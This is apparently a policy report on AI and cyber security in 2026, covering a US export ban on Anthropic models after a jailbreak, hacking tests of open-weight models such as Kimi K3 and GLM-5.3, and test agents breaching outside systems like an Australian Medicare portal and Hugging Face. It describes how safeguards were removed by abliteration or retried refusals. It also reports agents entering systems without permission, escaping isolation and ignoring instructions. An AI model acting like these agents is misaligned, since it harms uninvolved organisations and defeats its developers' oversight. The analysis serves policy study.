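According to Sacks, a trusted partner of both sides had shown that the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon. He said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and turned to export control as a last resort when Anthropic refused. If that account is right, a foreign intelligence service could have used a public product to gain capabilities that Anthropic had reserved for vetted partners. The danger was plausible, because Anthropic had reported Chinese state-sponsored hackers misusing its coding agent the year before.

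The government had few other tools. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* notes that the United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so officials who want to stop a release must improvise with powers written for other purposes. The executive order was voluntary, so it could not stop one. Controlling access to running models also had some support. Two months earlier, Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) had recommended it as one layer among several, on the grounds that controls on chips alone were easy to get around.

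Anthropic disputes the facts and says the jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could also find. A security researcher quoted in R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* thought the testers had asked questions that any normal defender would ask. The public evidence isn't enough to determine how much the jailbreak unlocked.

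Even if the government's account is accurate, the order was poorly targeted. The jailbreak concerned Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also took Mythos 5 away from defenders whom Anthropic had vetted. A rule based on nationality would not have stopped an American criminal or a foreign spy who opened an account under a false name. Rozenshtein adds that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable capabilities. He also notes that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, celebrated the decision. This doesn't prove that the motive was political, but it made the security explanation harder for outsiders to trust.

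### Objections at home and abroad

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models. Two days before the letter, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for mandatory testing by outside experts, according to Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*. The company objected to the process. Developers had no published standard for what would trigger a ban. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and did not need to. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS publish the technical features that concern it in an existing list category for newly controlled items, so that all developers would face the same threshold.

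The directive made no exception for allies. The UK's AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release, but British users lost access along with everyone else, and the exemption of 26 June went to American organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, French President Emmanuel Macron publicly objected that Europe's governments could not rely on models that could disappear overnight. CEPA, a Washington think tank that works on relations with Europe, concluded that an order meant to stop cyberattacks had hurt cyber defenders.

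Customers had almost no remedy either. Woodward and Rogoyski explain that ordinary supply contracts and continuity plans deal with a provider that fails, but here the provider was obeying the law and could not restore the service. Companies that used the models through large cloud platforms also lost access, because the legal duty fell on Anthropic. A foreign hospital would have had to wait for Anthropic to apply for a licence on its behalf.

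Some foreign customers may respond by choosing Chinese suppliers. CEPA's *Mythos danger false alarm* describes European and Asian customers looking for less erratic sources, and Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will turn to China. Losing two models for 18 days gives customers a reason to switch, but a weak one if they have to rebuild a whole system around another supplier. China could also restrict its own companies' models, so a government that switched would still depend on a foreign government's decisions unless it held a copy of the weights and could run them itself.

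### What the government has adopted since

In November 2026 BIS issued a rule on remote access, but it applies to chip exports. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under US arms embargoes. The rule took effect on 19 November, although National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives 19 January 2027 as the deadline for comments.

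The rule finally repealed the Diffusion rule, including its control on model weights, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). It set no criteria for access to running models. The Remote Access Security Act had not become law by mid-November, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Six months after the letter to Anthropic, foreign governments still had no published criteria for what might cause their hospitals to lose access to an American model.

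The November rule also makes it harder for some of those governments to reduce their dependence. Exporters now generally need a licence to send advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand unless the recipient is an American company or its subsidiary. BIS says chips sent to these countries are at higher risk of being diverted to prohibited users. A Brazilian company that wants to run models in Brazil therefore has more difficulty getting chips than an American cloud provider operating there.

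### A pattern or an exception

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that the events of June 2026 are part of a pattern, because governments tend to reuse a power once they have tried it. They point to the executive order's process for reviewing models and to reports that other leading developers have accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems. Mayer Brown reports that on the day of Lutnick's second letter, another developer announced that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* calls the American system a "de-facto licensing regime".

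Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. The executive order came before the letter, is voluntary and disclaims mandatory licensing, so it is poor evidence that the government had become more willing to impose bans. The November rule did not affect models already running. The government also reversed itself within three weeks, and American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which makes another worldwide shutdown expensive. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge generalising from a single case.

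The US government had a say over at least two developers' early customers in June alone, which is good evidence of a pattern in who gets new models first. Existing users have suddenly lost access to a model once. A government planning its defences needs diplomacy and good relations with the developer if it expects to be left out of early access, and a second system ready for immediate use if it expects a shutdown. The legal theory behind the June letter remains untested in court and the US government has not renounced it, so a second system is a reasonable precaution even if another shutdown is unlikely.

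### What encryption and GPS suggest

Woodward and Rogoyski draw on two earlier American attempts to control strategic technologies. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Researchers published the methods anyway, programmers spread them in open-source software, and industry lobbied against the rules. By 2000 the government had largely dismantled the restrictions.

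The precedent of encryption applies well to models with published weights, which anyone can copy at almost no cost, but poorly to Fable 5. Encryption escaped control because anyone who knew how it worked could reproduce it, whereas a foreigner who knows roughly how Fable 5 works still lacks the weights and the enormous computing power needed to train a rival. A control on a model that stays on its developer's servers could therefore last much longer. Woodward and Rogoyski add that even a control that eventually fails can shut a country out for months or years while the models improve.

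Their other example is GPS, the American satellite navigation system. For years the United States deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. That possibility was enough to make Europe, despite decades of alliance with Washington, build Galileo. China built BeiDou and Russia revived GLONASS for the same reason, and the three systems together cost tens of billions of dollars.

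The political lesson of GPS applies well to AI, since Macron's complaint about AI could also have been made about GPS. The economics are different. A navigation satellite can work for many years, and a rival system only has to give accurate positions. A frontier model may fall behind within months, so a country that matched the leaders once would have to start spending again almost immediately.

### Whether other countries can build their own models

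Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates by Epoch AI, a research group, that the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and 3.5-fold a year since 2020. If these trends continue, the largest training runs will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 specialised chips costs $3–5 billion and needs as much as 180 megawatts of power. Experienced researchers are scarce even for governments that can pay them.

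Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so after three years the same result takes less than a twentieth of the original computation. A country can therefore afford to match last year's models much sooner than this year's, but an attacker may be using this year's.

Large national programmes have not removed the dependence on foreign suppliers:

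| Programme | Scale | What still comes from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | About $148 billion invested since early 2024; plans for a 5-gigawatt campus | US chips, supplied on US conditions |
| Saudi Arabia | Over $100 billion planned | US technology, governed by US rules |
| European Union | Target of €200 billion; four or five sites with about 100,000 chips each | Chips |
| India | Models for Indian languages; a supercomputer paid for by the UAE | Capital and chips |
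| Kenya | Data centres powered by geothermal energy | Platforms and hardware |

These sums mix money already spent with targets, so they cannot be used to rank the programmes. Colossus 2, a single American site, has about 550,000 chips, more than all the planned EU sites together. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, found that about 70 per cent of the national projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those partners were American. It concludes in its index that countries building national data centres to escape American cloud companies mostly shift their dependence to another part of the American supply chain.

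Wealth has given the UAE little certainty about its access to American chips. It accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China, but still came under a new licence requirement for chips in November 2026. Deals involving only preapproved organisations are exempt.

Britain has strong researchers and respected security agencies, and is spending £2 billion to expand public computing power twentyfold by 2030. Its Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts, while a single frontier training cluster draws roughly 25 to 35 times as much. A group of British firms is training a national model on Isambard-AI, but nobody in government claims it will match the leading American models. If Britain cannot keep up, countries with fewer resources, such as Kenya, cannot either.

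### Cheaper forms of independence

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore recommend that dependent states give up on training frontier models and buy a set of more modest capabilities. Their cost figures are rough orders of magnitude:

| Capability | Approximate cost | What it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic computers that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical services | Tens of millions to low hundreds of millions of dollars | A foreign supplier cutting off access |
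| Control over national data, with legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal and administrative | Foreign access to sensitive data |
| Existing models adapted to national languages and needs | Under $10 million per model | Neglect by the market |
| Skilled staff who can test and operate models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Inability to judge or use what is available |

Only the first of these would have helped directly on 12 June, and only if a country already had a model stored on its own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to practise switching to such a model and to use at least two outside suppliers, preferably from different producer states. A US presidential memorandum of June 2026 similarly directs national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and keep control of their own systems.

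A weaker model can do a lot of defensive work, such as sorting through security logs, reviewing code and deciding which patches to install first. It is less likely than a frontier model to find unknown flaws, so a country that relies on it would still depend on others to discover and patch them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore also want states to negotiate guarantees of continued access and share the cost of computing facilities.

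Even these cheaper options, at tens of millions of dollars, may be a poor first purchase for a government whose hospitals run unpatched software and use default passwords. Woodward and Rogoyski think such a government would almost certainly gain more protection from fixing those weaknesses than from training a model. Fixing them would probably also give more protection than a new computing centre until the hospitals have staff who can act on what the centre's models find.

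## Kimi K3 and other models whose weights anyone can download

On 16 July 2026, about two weeks after the United States lifted its restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. It has since published the weights, so anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, describes it as the first open model of its size, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that it came second to Fable 5 in one test of office work.

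Every user lost access to Fable 5 within hours of a single letter from the Commerce Department. No one can withdraw Kimi K3 this way, because neither Moonshot nor any government controls all the computers that now hold a copy.

### What publishing the weights changes

The developer of a closed model can monitor its users, improve safeguards, ban an account or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* If Moonshot later found that Kimi K3 was more dangerous than it had thought, it could delete the download page, but existing copies would still work.

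A developer can train a model to refuse harmful requests before publishing it, but users can undo that training. Anthropic's researchers did so with GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu) released in August 2026. They used "abliteration", which alters a model so that it refuses less. The altered version could still do most of its normal tasks, according to *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026).

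Attackers may not even need to alter the model. When DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, refused some of AISI's tasks, the testers got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

Moonshot also has no list of the people who run Kimi K3 on their own computers, and no record of what they ask it to do. The licence does little to change this, because its terms protect Moonshot's business and a criminal would ignore them. Moonshot requires companies that sell access to models to sign a separate agreement if they earn more than $20 million in a year, and the largest products must display the name "Kimi K3".

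### Who can run a model this large

Few people own a computer that could run Kimi K3. Even at half a byte per parameter, the weights take up about 1.4 terabytes, and they must all fit in the memory of specialised chips for the model to run at a useful speed. Moonshot recommends at least 64 of these chips, according to Pipeshift's *How to Use and Deploy Kimi K3*. Woodward and Rogoyski's figure for large clusters implies a price of $30,000 to $50,000 per chip, so 64 would cost roughly $2–3 million. A health ministry could afford this, but a single hospital probably couldn't.

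Expensive hardware is less of a barrier to attackers than it seems, because they can rent the chips or pay a company that hosts the model and charges by use. Such a company could monitor its customers, but an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

Smaller models weaken the barrier further. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, about a ninth as many as Kimi K3, but is better at writing exploits. Anthropic also gave an even smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, public information about two flaws, including one in Chrome. GLM-5.3-Flash combined the flaws into a working exploit for $20.40, with eight hours of computation and 20 minutes of human attention.

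### The British and American test of Kimi K3

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published the weights. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* came out on 23 July 2026.

The main test was ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent vulnerabilities in the part of Chrome that runs the code on web pages. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into an exploit, earning credit for each stage it reaches. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. The institutes also used The Last Ones, the simulated 32-step attack on a company. Mythos Preview had been the first to complete it.

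| | GLM-5.2, the previous best open-weight model | Kimi K3 | Most capable closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Much higher (shown only in a chart) |
| Arbitrary code execution, out of 41 tasks | Not given in the text | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on The Last Ones, in 10 attempts | Not given in the text | 1 | 6 or 7 |

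Kimi K3 was therefore the best open-weight model for hacking at the time, but it was well behind the closed models. UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete attack that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, once someone tells it to and gives it access to the network.

The institutes call the results preliminary. Because of how Kimi K3 was hosted, they could run only some of their usual tests, and their estimate of its overall cyber ability is based only on ExploitBench. The Last Ones has no defenders and contains a planted attack route. The model succeeded once in ten attempts, which is too small a sample to show how often it would succeed.

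The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. The public versions of the closed models would refuse much of the work, so for a criminal choosing between publicly available models, the gap is smaller than it appears in the table.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

AISI measures the lag by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as a new open-weight one, then counting the months between their releases. On short exercises, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier in February. On simulated networks, it matched only Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier in November 2025. AISI gives more weight to the short exercises because it has many more of them. CAISI also found that GLM-5.2's cyber skills were similar to those of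 Opus 4.6.

| Tester | Open-weight models | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | Releases from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4–7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.3 | About 4 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

AISI warned in July that its estimate did not show whether open-weight models would repeat the jump that Mythos Preview had made in April. Within five months, GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports Anthropic's own tests, in which GLM-5.3 completed 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench and Mythos Preview completed 56. These success rates are lower than the 20 of 41 tasks in the joint assessment, but that figure describes the best closed models of July, and the two teams may have run the benchmark differently.

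Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open weights as dangerous. But *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai's own model card, says that cyber capability "developed faster than we expected". Japan's AI Safety Institute found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (日本時事新聞, 2026).

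GLM-5.3 does less well on longer attacks. It completed 3 of 13 scenarios in Irregular's tests, while GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 in a different set, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses Epoch AI's index of cyber capability and estimates a longer lag than CAISI did. The estimates for 2026 are shorter than most for 2025, but they vary too much to show whether the lag is still shrinking.

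Astra was released in September 2026. If the four-to-seven-month lag holds, an open-weight model with similar cyber skills would appear between January and April 2027. It may take longer if Astra was an unusually large advance, but a hospital that prepares its defences for those dates loses little if the model arrives later.

### Insurance for countries without their own models

A government that has downloaded Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever the US government, the Chinese government or Moonshot decides. The June directive made such a fallback urgent. The government can also run the model without sending data abroad, so a Kenyan hospital could have its systems checked without revealing their weaknesses to a foreign company. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research because certain experiments need direct access to a model's parameters.

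Open weights also let a country test a model without the developer's permission. Japan's institute published its own assessment of GLM-5.3, whereas a government that wants to test Mythos 5 has to ask Anthropic. Few governments have staff who could do such a test, but those that do could share their results with the rest.

Models with downloadable weights have less of a cost advantage than people often assume. AISI estimates that a long attempt on a simulated network costs $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. But DeepSeek V4-Pro is also the weakest of these models, and Moonshot did not price Kimi K3 as a discount product.

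Woodward and Rogoyski recommend open-weight models as part of a country's insurance, though they consider this insurance "more politically exposed than is commonly assumed". A country can keep a downloaded model permanently, but the model soon becomes outdated, and staying within a few months of the frontier depends on someone continuing to release new ones. Most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. If those companies stopped releasing them, or Beijing made them stop, countries that relied on them would have models that fell further behind every month.

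The models can also be unreliable. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 reached correct answers in a test by repeatedly reproducing code from memory after being told not to. A security team would have to check such a model's work before letting it change anything on a hospital's network.

### The same capability for attackers

Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, describes one way open weights help attackers. Firefox's developers publish the code that fixes a flaw before the update reaches users. In Epoch AI's tests, GLM-5.3 used this code to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each. Even a country that installed every update on the day it appeared would have been exposed. Browser makers can reduce the danger by shortening the delay, but the many smaller projects that also develop software in public may not have the staff to do so.

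Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, thinks people have exaggerated the risk. In early autumn he argued that the world would have been more or less fine if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos Preview's weights in April. His evidence was that GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month and little seemed to have changed. A wave of critical vulnerabilities in widely used software followed, which some called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He now expects an expensive period in which the software industry has to change how it works.

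Lambert's strongest point is that an exploit is only one step in an attack. To use a flaw in Firefox, an attacker still has to get the victim to visit a prepared website. He also thinks open models help balance attack and defence, since defenders can use them too. This second argument is most convincing for companies with security engineers.

October's events don't settle the argument, because Lambert does not show that open-weight models caused the attacks that followed. Two months without a disaster are evidence against the most alarming predictions, but they are little guide to 2027, when attackers will have had time to learn to use these models and better ones may be available.

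### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 was released during a dispute over whether other countries should rely on American or Chinese models. On 17 July, the day after the release, Xi Jinping said in Shanghai that AI should be a "symphony of international cooperation". He promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, as Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) reports.

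The White House science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, which means training its own model on their answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 is weaker at exploits than at other work. That would make sense if the closed models had refused to write exploits, leaving few for Moonshot to copy, but Kimi K3's weakness at exploits doesn't prove the accusation.

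Despite the quarrel, Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3, and Z.ai followed with GLM-5.3 in August. On 17 August OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, publicly warned about open-weight models with cyber skills close to the frontier. OpenAI sells access to closed models, so it would benefit commercially from restrictions on open ones.

US restrictions could stop American agencies from using Kimi K3 or American cloud companies from hosting it, but they could not stop someone from running a copy in Nairobi or on a criminal's rented server. They would also take the model away from American defenders, who are more likely than criminals to obey the restrictions. Restrictions on closed models also lose some of their value because, as Lawfare argues, freely available models are already useful for many offensive tasks.

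### What the rules say about publishing weights

The UN norms and the cybercrime convention set no conditions for publishing a model's weights, and the Wassenaar list generally exempts publicly available software. The EU AI Act's duties for models with systemic risk do apply to open-weight models on the EU market. The Commission can order a model off that market, but it cannot retrieve copies that people have already downloaded.

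The Act's computation threshold could miss gains in cyber ability like GLM-5.3's, because Z.ai built it on the same base model as GLM-5.2 and all the improvement came from further training.

China's Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover companies that offer such services to the public in mainland China. They exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public there, and contain no separate rules on publishing weights. They therefore apply to a chatbot that Moonshot runs for Chinese users, but do not require Moonshot to consider what someone abroad might do with a downloaded copy of its model.

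As a precaution, Z.ai announced on 14 August that it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai used the time to test the model with vetted security partners, then published the weights under a licence that permits almost any use. Anthropic later got past the finished model's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of its simulated attempts, so the extra work on those safeguards achieved little.

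A delay can still help if defenders use it to find and repair flaws, but two weeks is less time than many organisations need to install a patch. Z.ai would lose customers if it waited longer and its competitors published first, and no rule requires those competitors to wait too.

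## AI agents that entered foreign systems, and who had to be told

In 2026 several developers found that AI agents in their own tests had entered other organisations' computers. The developers had watched these tests less closely than their customers' use of their models, which a developer can monitor if it keeps the weights private. On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. This was apparently the first known breach of a government system by an AI agent acting against its developer's wishes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI learned of the breach in August and told the Australian government on 10 September.

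### The Medicare portal

OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released on 23 November, to reconstruct what happened next. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government statistics body. It then got past the restrictions on a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, where it read aggregate statistics and internal file names and wrote a small test file to the server. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

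| Australian date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | By now OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw, tells Australia's signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
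| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese makes it public | About 14 weeks |

OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice the breach, and found it only because it was searching the records of billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face attack in July. A reporting deadline would not have shortened that delay, because OpenAI could not report a breach it had not noticed. But OpenAI then waited four more weeks before telling anyone in Australia.

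At a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. He now thought it better to tell them "even with partial information", Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports. He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email.

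The Australian government lost time too. OpenAI had written to a public mailbox for security tips, which attracted hoaxes and was checked once a day. A briefing for the minister on 18 September described the incident as "low impact" and identified no regulatory implications. That was a reasonable description of the damage, but it missed why the case mattered. A foreign company's unreleased model had broken into a government system without anyone asking it to. The AI Safety Institute heard about it only after someone in the minister's office asked whether the agency had been in touch with the institute.

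OpenAI's agents took data, some of it non-public, from at least five Australian federal and state government websites, including Medicare's. By October OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), OpenAI's review covers tests going back to November 2025. OpenAI put the cost of searching about 50 petabytes of data at more than $500,000 a day. Only OpenAI has the records, so outsiders could not do the review even if they had the money.

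### Hugging Face and the other breaches

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American company, on 11–13 July during a test of their hacking skills. Hugging Face discovered the intrusion before OpenAI did and disclosed it on 16 July. OpenAI discovered it on 20 July, according to its technical report on the incident. METR's independent investigation found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had taken part.

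Anthropic then searched its old tests. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. By 9 September it had disclosed a fourth incident, according to Reuters.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face | Anthropic's first three cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18 June | 11–13 July | From April |
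| Developer found out | By 12 August | 20 July | Late July |
| Victim found out | 10–11 September, from OpenAI | By 16 July, by itself | Unclear |
| Government found out | 10–11 September, as the victim | Unclear | Unclear |
| Public found out | Late September | 16 July from Hugging Face, by 22 July from OpenAI | 30 July |

By 6 August, Meta had disclosed that its AI had hacked another company, according to a BBC report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* also covers an incident involving Moonshot AI and states that Anthropic, Meta and Moonshot all reported their incidents months after they happened.

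Other cases became public because outsiders noticed them. NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes* reports that OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a library of software packages, only after third parties made it public. OpenAI also knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring, but said nothing until Reuters reported it in September. The company explained that the wiki episode was not a security incident.

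### How a company's test can reach another country

A company's internal test can cause harm abroad if the agent can reach the internet. The Medicare agent needed internet access because its task was to look up public information. The Hugging Face agents were supposed to be cut off from the internet, but OpenAI's barriers failed. In both cases, the agents lacked some of the safeguards that OpenAI puts on its public models, which made them more dangerous in that respect.

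The number of tests also matters. If only one agent run in 100 million ended in a breach, a developer that did a billion runs would still cause ten breaches. The websites' owners haven't agreed to the tests and usually don't know when one is under way.

Woodward and Rogoyski object to calling such agents rogue, because it draws attention away from the people who removed the safeguards and isolated the test badly. In their view, the Hugging Face agents followed OpenAI's instructions to find complex paths through a computer system. That explanation fits the Medicare case less well, since OpenAI had asked for research on health spending. But OpenAI still decided to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to the internet.

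Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that much of the near-term danger comes from poor containment, and that any organisation can practise containment on its own systems. A country whose systems are entered by a foreign agent has less control. Australia, for example, cannot inspect a test in San Francisco. Kwon suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. This is sensible because criminals can use agents too, but it means the victims pay for a developer's mistake.

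### Which notices the law required

No Australian law required OpenAI to report the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the parliamentary inquiry that notification was at their own discretion, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. Australia does prohibit computer intrusion, and ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that ministers asked a task force to consider whether anyone had committed an offence. In November it was still unclear whether the breach had broken any law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026).

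OpenAI had accepted the EU Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* cited that limit when OpenAI claimed in September that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour. Counted from 12 August, the report would have been due by 17 August. But it would have gone to Brussels, and it is doubtful that the Code covers an intrusion in Australia, since whether the AI Act applies to internal tests is disputed even when the EU is affected.

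As enacted in 2025, California's law on frontier AI requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to a state office, which it defines mainly in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk. A breach that exposed aggregate health statistics would probably not qualify, and the law gives foreign victims no right to a warning.

On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make reporting mandatory and create an AI regulator able to impose significant penalties. However, EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) explains that the review behind the announcement only recommends that officials consider time limits for reporting. It does not create a duty to report or set a start date. The government plans to introduce a bill in 2027.

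The planned standards would apply to frontier AI companies that want to operate in Australia. OpenAI does, so it would have a strong reason to comply. Like the EU's Act, the law would have little influence over a developer that stays out of the market, and Kenya would have less leverage if it passed the same law.

### Why reporting across borders is hard

#### No common definition

The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, defined an AI incident in 2024 as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to actual harm. If the harm is only plausible, the OECD calls the event a hazard. OpenAI judges misalignment by the model's behaviour, whether or not it causes harm. Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour* summarises misalignment as behaviour inconsistent with a model's intended goals, instructions or safety constraints.

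| Definition | What counts | Does the Medicare breach count? |
|---|---|---|
| OECD | Harm to health, critical infrastructure, legal rights, property, communities or the environment | Perhaps only as a hazard, since the agent disrupted nothing |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Depends on the meaning of "serious" |
| OpenAI's framework | Misaligned behaviour | Yes |
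| Australia's planned standards | Incidents such as misaligned behaviour | Yes |

Defining reportable incidents by harm keeps the number of reports manageable, but it misses warnings like the Medicare breach, which caused little damage despite a significant loss of control. Defining them by behaviour catches those warnings but also many trivial cases, such as an agent uploading a harmless file without permission. A shared reporting system could use both definitions, with urgent notice of any entry into someone else's system and periodic summaries of other incidents.

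#### No agreed recipient

Four Australian bodies had reason to know about the Medicare breach: Services Australia, the signals intelligence agency, the national cyber security coordinator and the AI Safety Institute. OpenAI wrote to only one of them. Australia at least has such bodies. A developer that needs to warn a Kenyan hospital may find no security contact there and have to work out which ministry would take the matter seriously. OpenAI had more than 100 organisations to inform, so it faced this problem many times.

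#### Doubt about who is behind an attack

A victim may not be able to tell a company's runaway test from a foreign intelligence operation, since both can look alike in the attacked system's records. The difference matters because a state is responsible for the actions of its spies but, beyond any duty of due diligence, not automatically for those of a private company. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche says it is unclear how Beijing or Washington would assure the other that such an intrusion was not a deliberate attack.

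Prompt notice from the developer's government would reduce suspicion of espionage, because a spy agency would be unlikely to announce its own operation. Some suspicion would remain, since a state whose hackers had been caught could claim that a company's test had gone wrong, and the victim would need the agent's records to check.

#### Fear of liability

A company that reports a breach gives prosecutors and the victim's lawyers evidence against itself. Kwon attributed the delay to uncertainty about the facts, and there is no public evidence that OpenAI delayed for fear of prosecution. Still, Australian ministers discussed criminal offences soon after learning of the breach, and other developers will have noticed. The worst incentive is to avoid looking for past breaches, since a developer that reviews its old tests may find some it must report.

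American aviation has a partial solution. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The aviation regulator also generally waives penalties for accidental violations if the pilot reports within ten days. Similar protection for AI companies should probably cover only fines for the breach itself, and only if the company reports quickly. If it also stopped victims from claiming compensation, developers would have less reason to contain their tests properly.

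### Proposals for a shared reporting system

The Medicare breach became public in the same week that AI developers addressed a high-level meeting of the UN Security Council. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports what four speakers proposed on 23 September:

- **Yoshua Bengio**, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI, wanted a common definition of AI incidents and a shared reporting mechanism.
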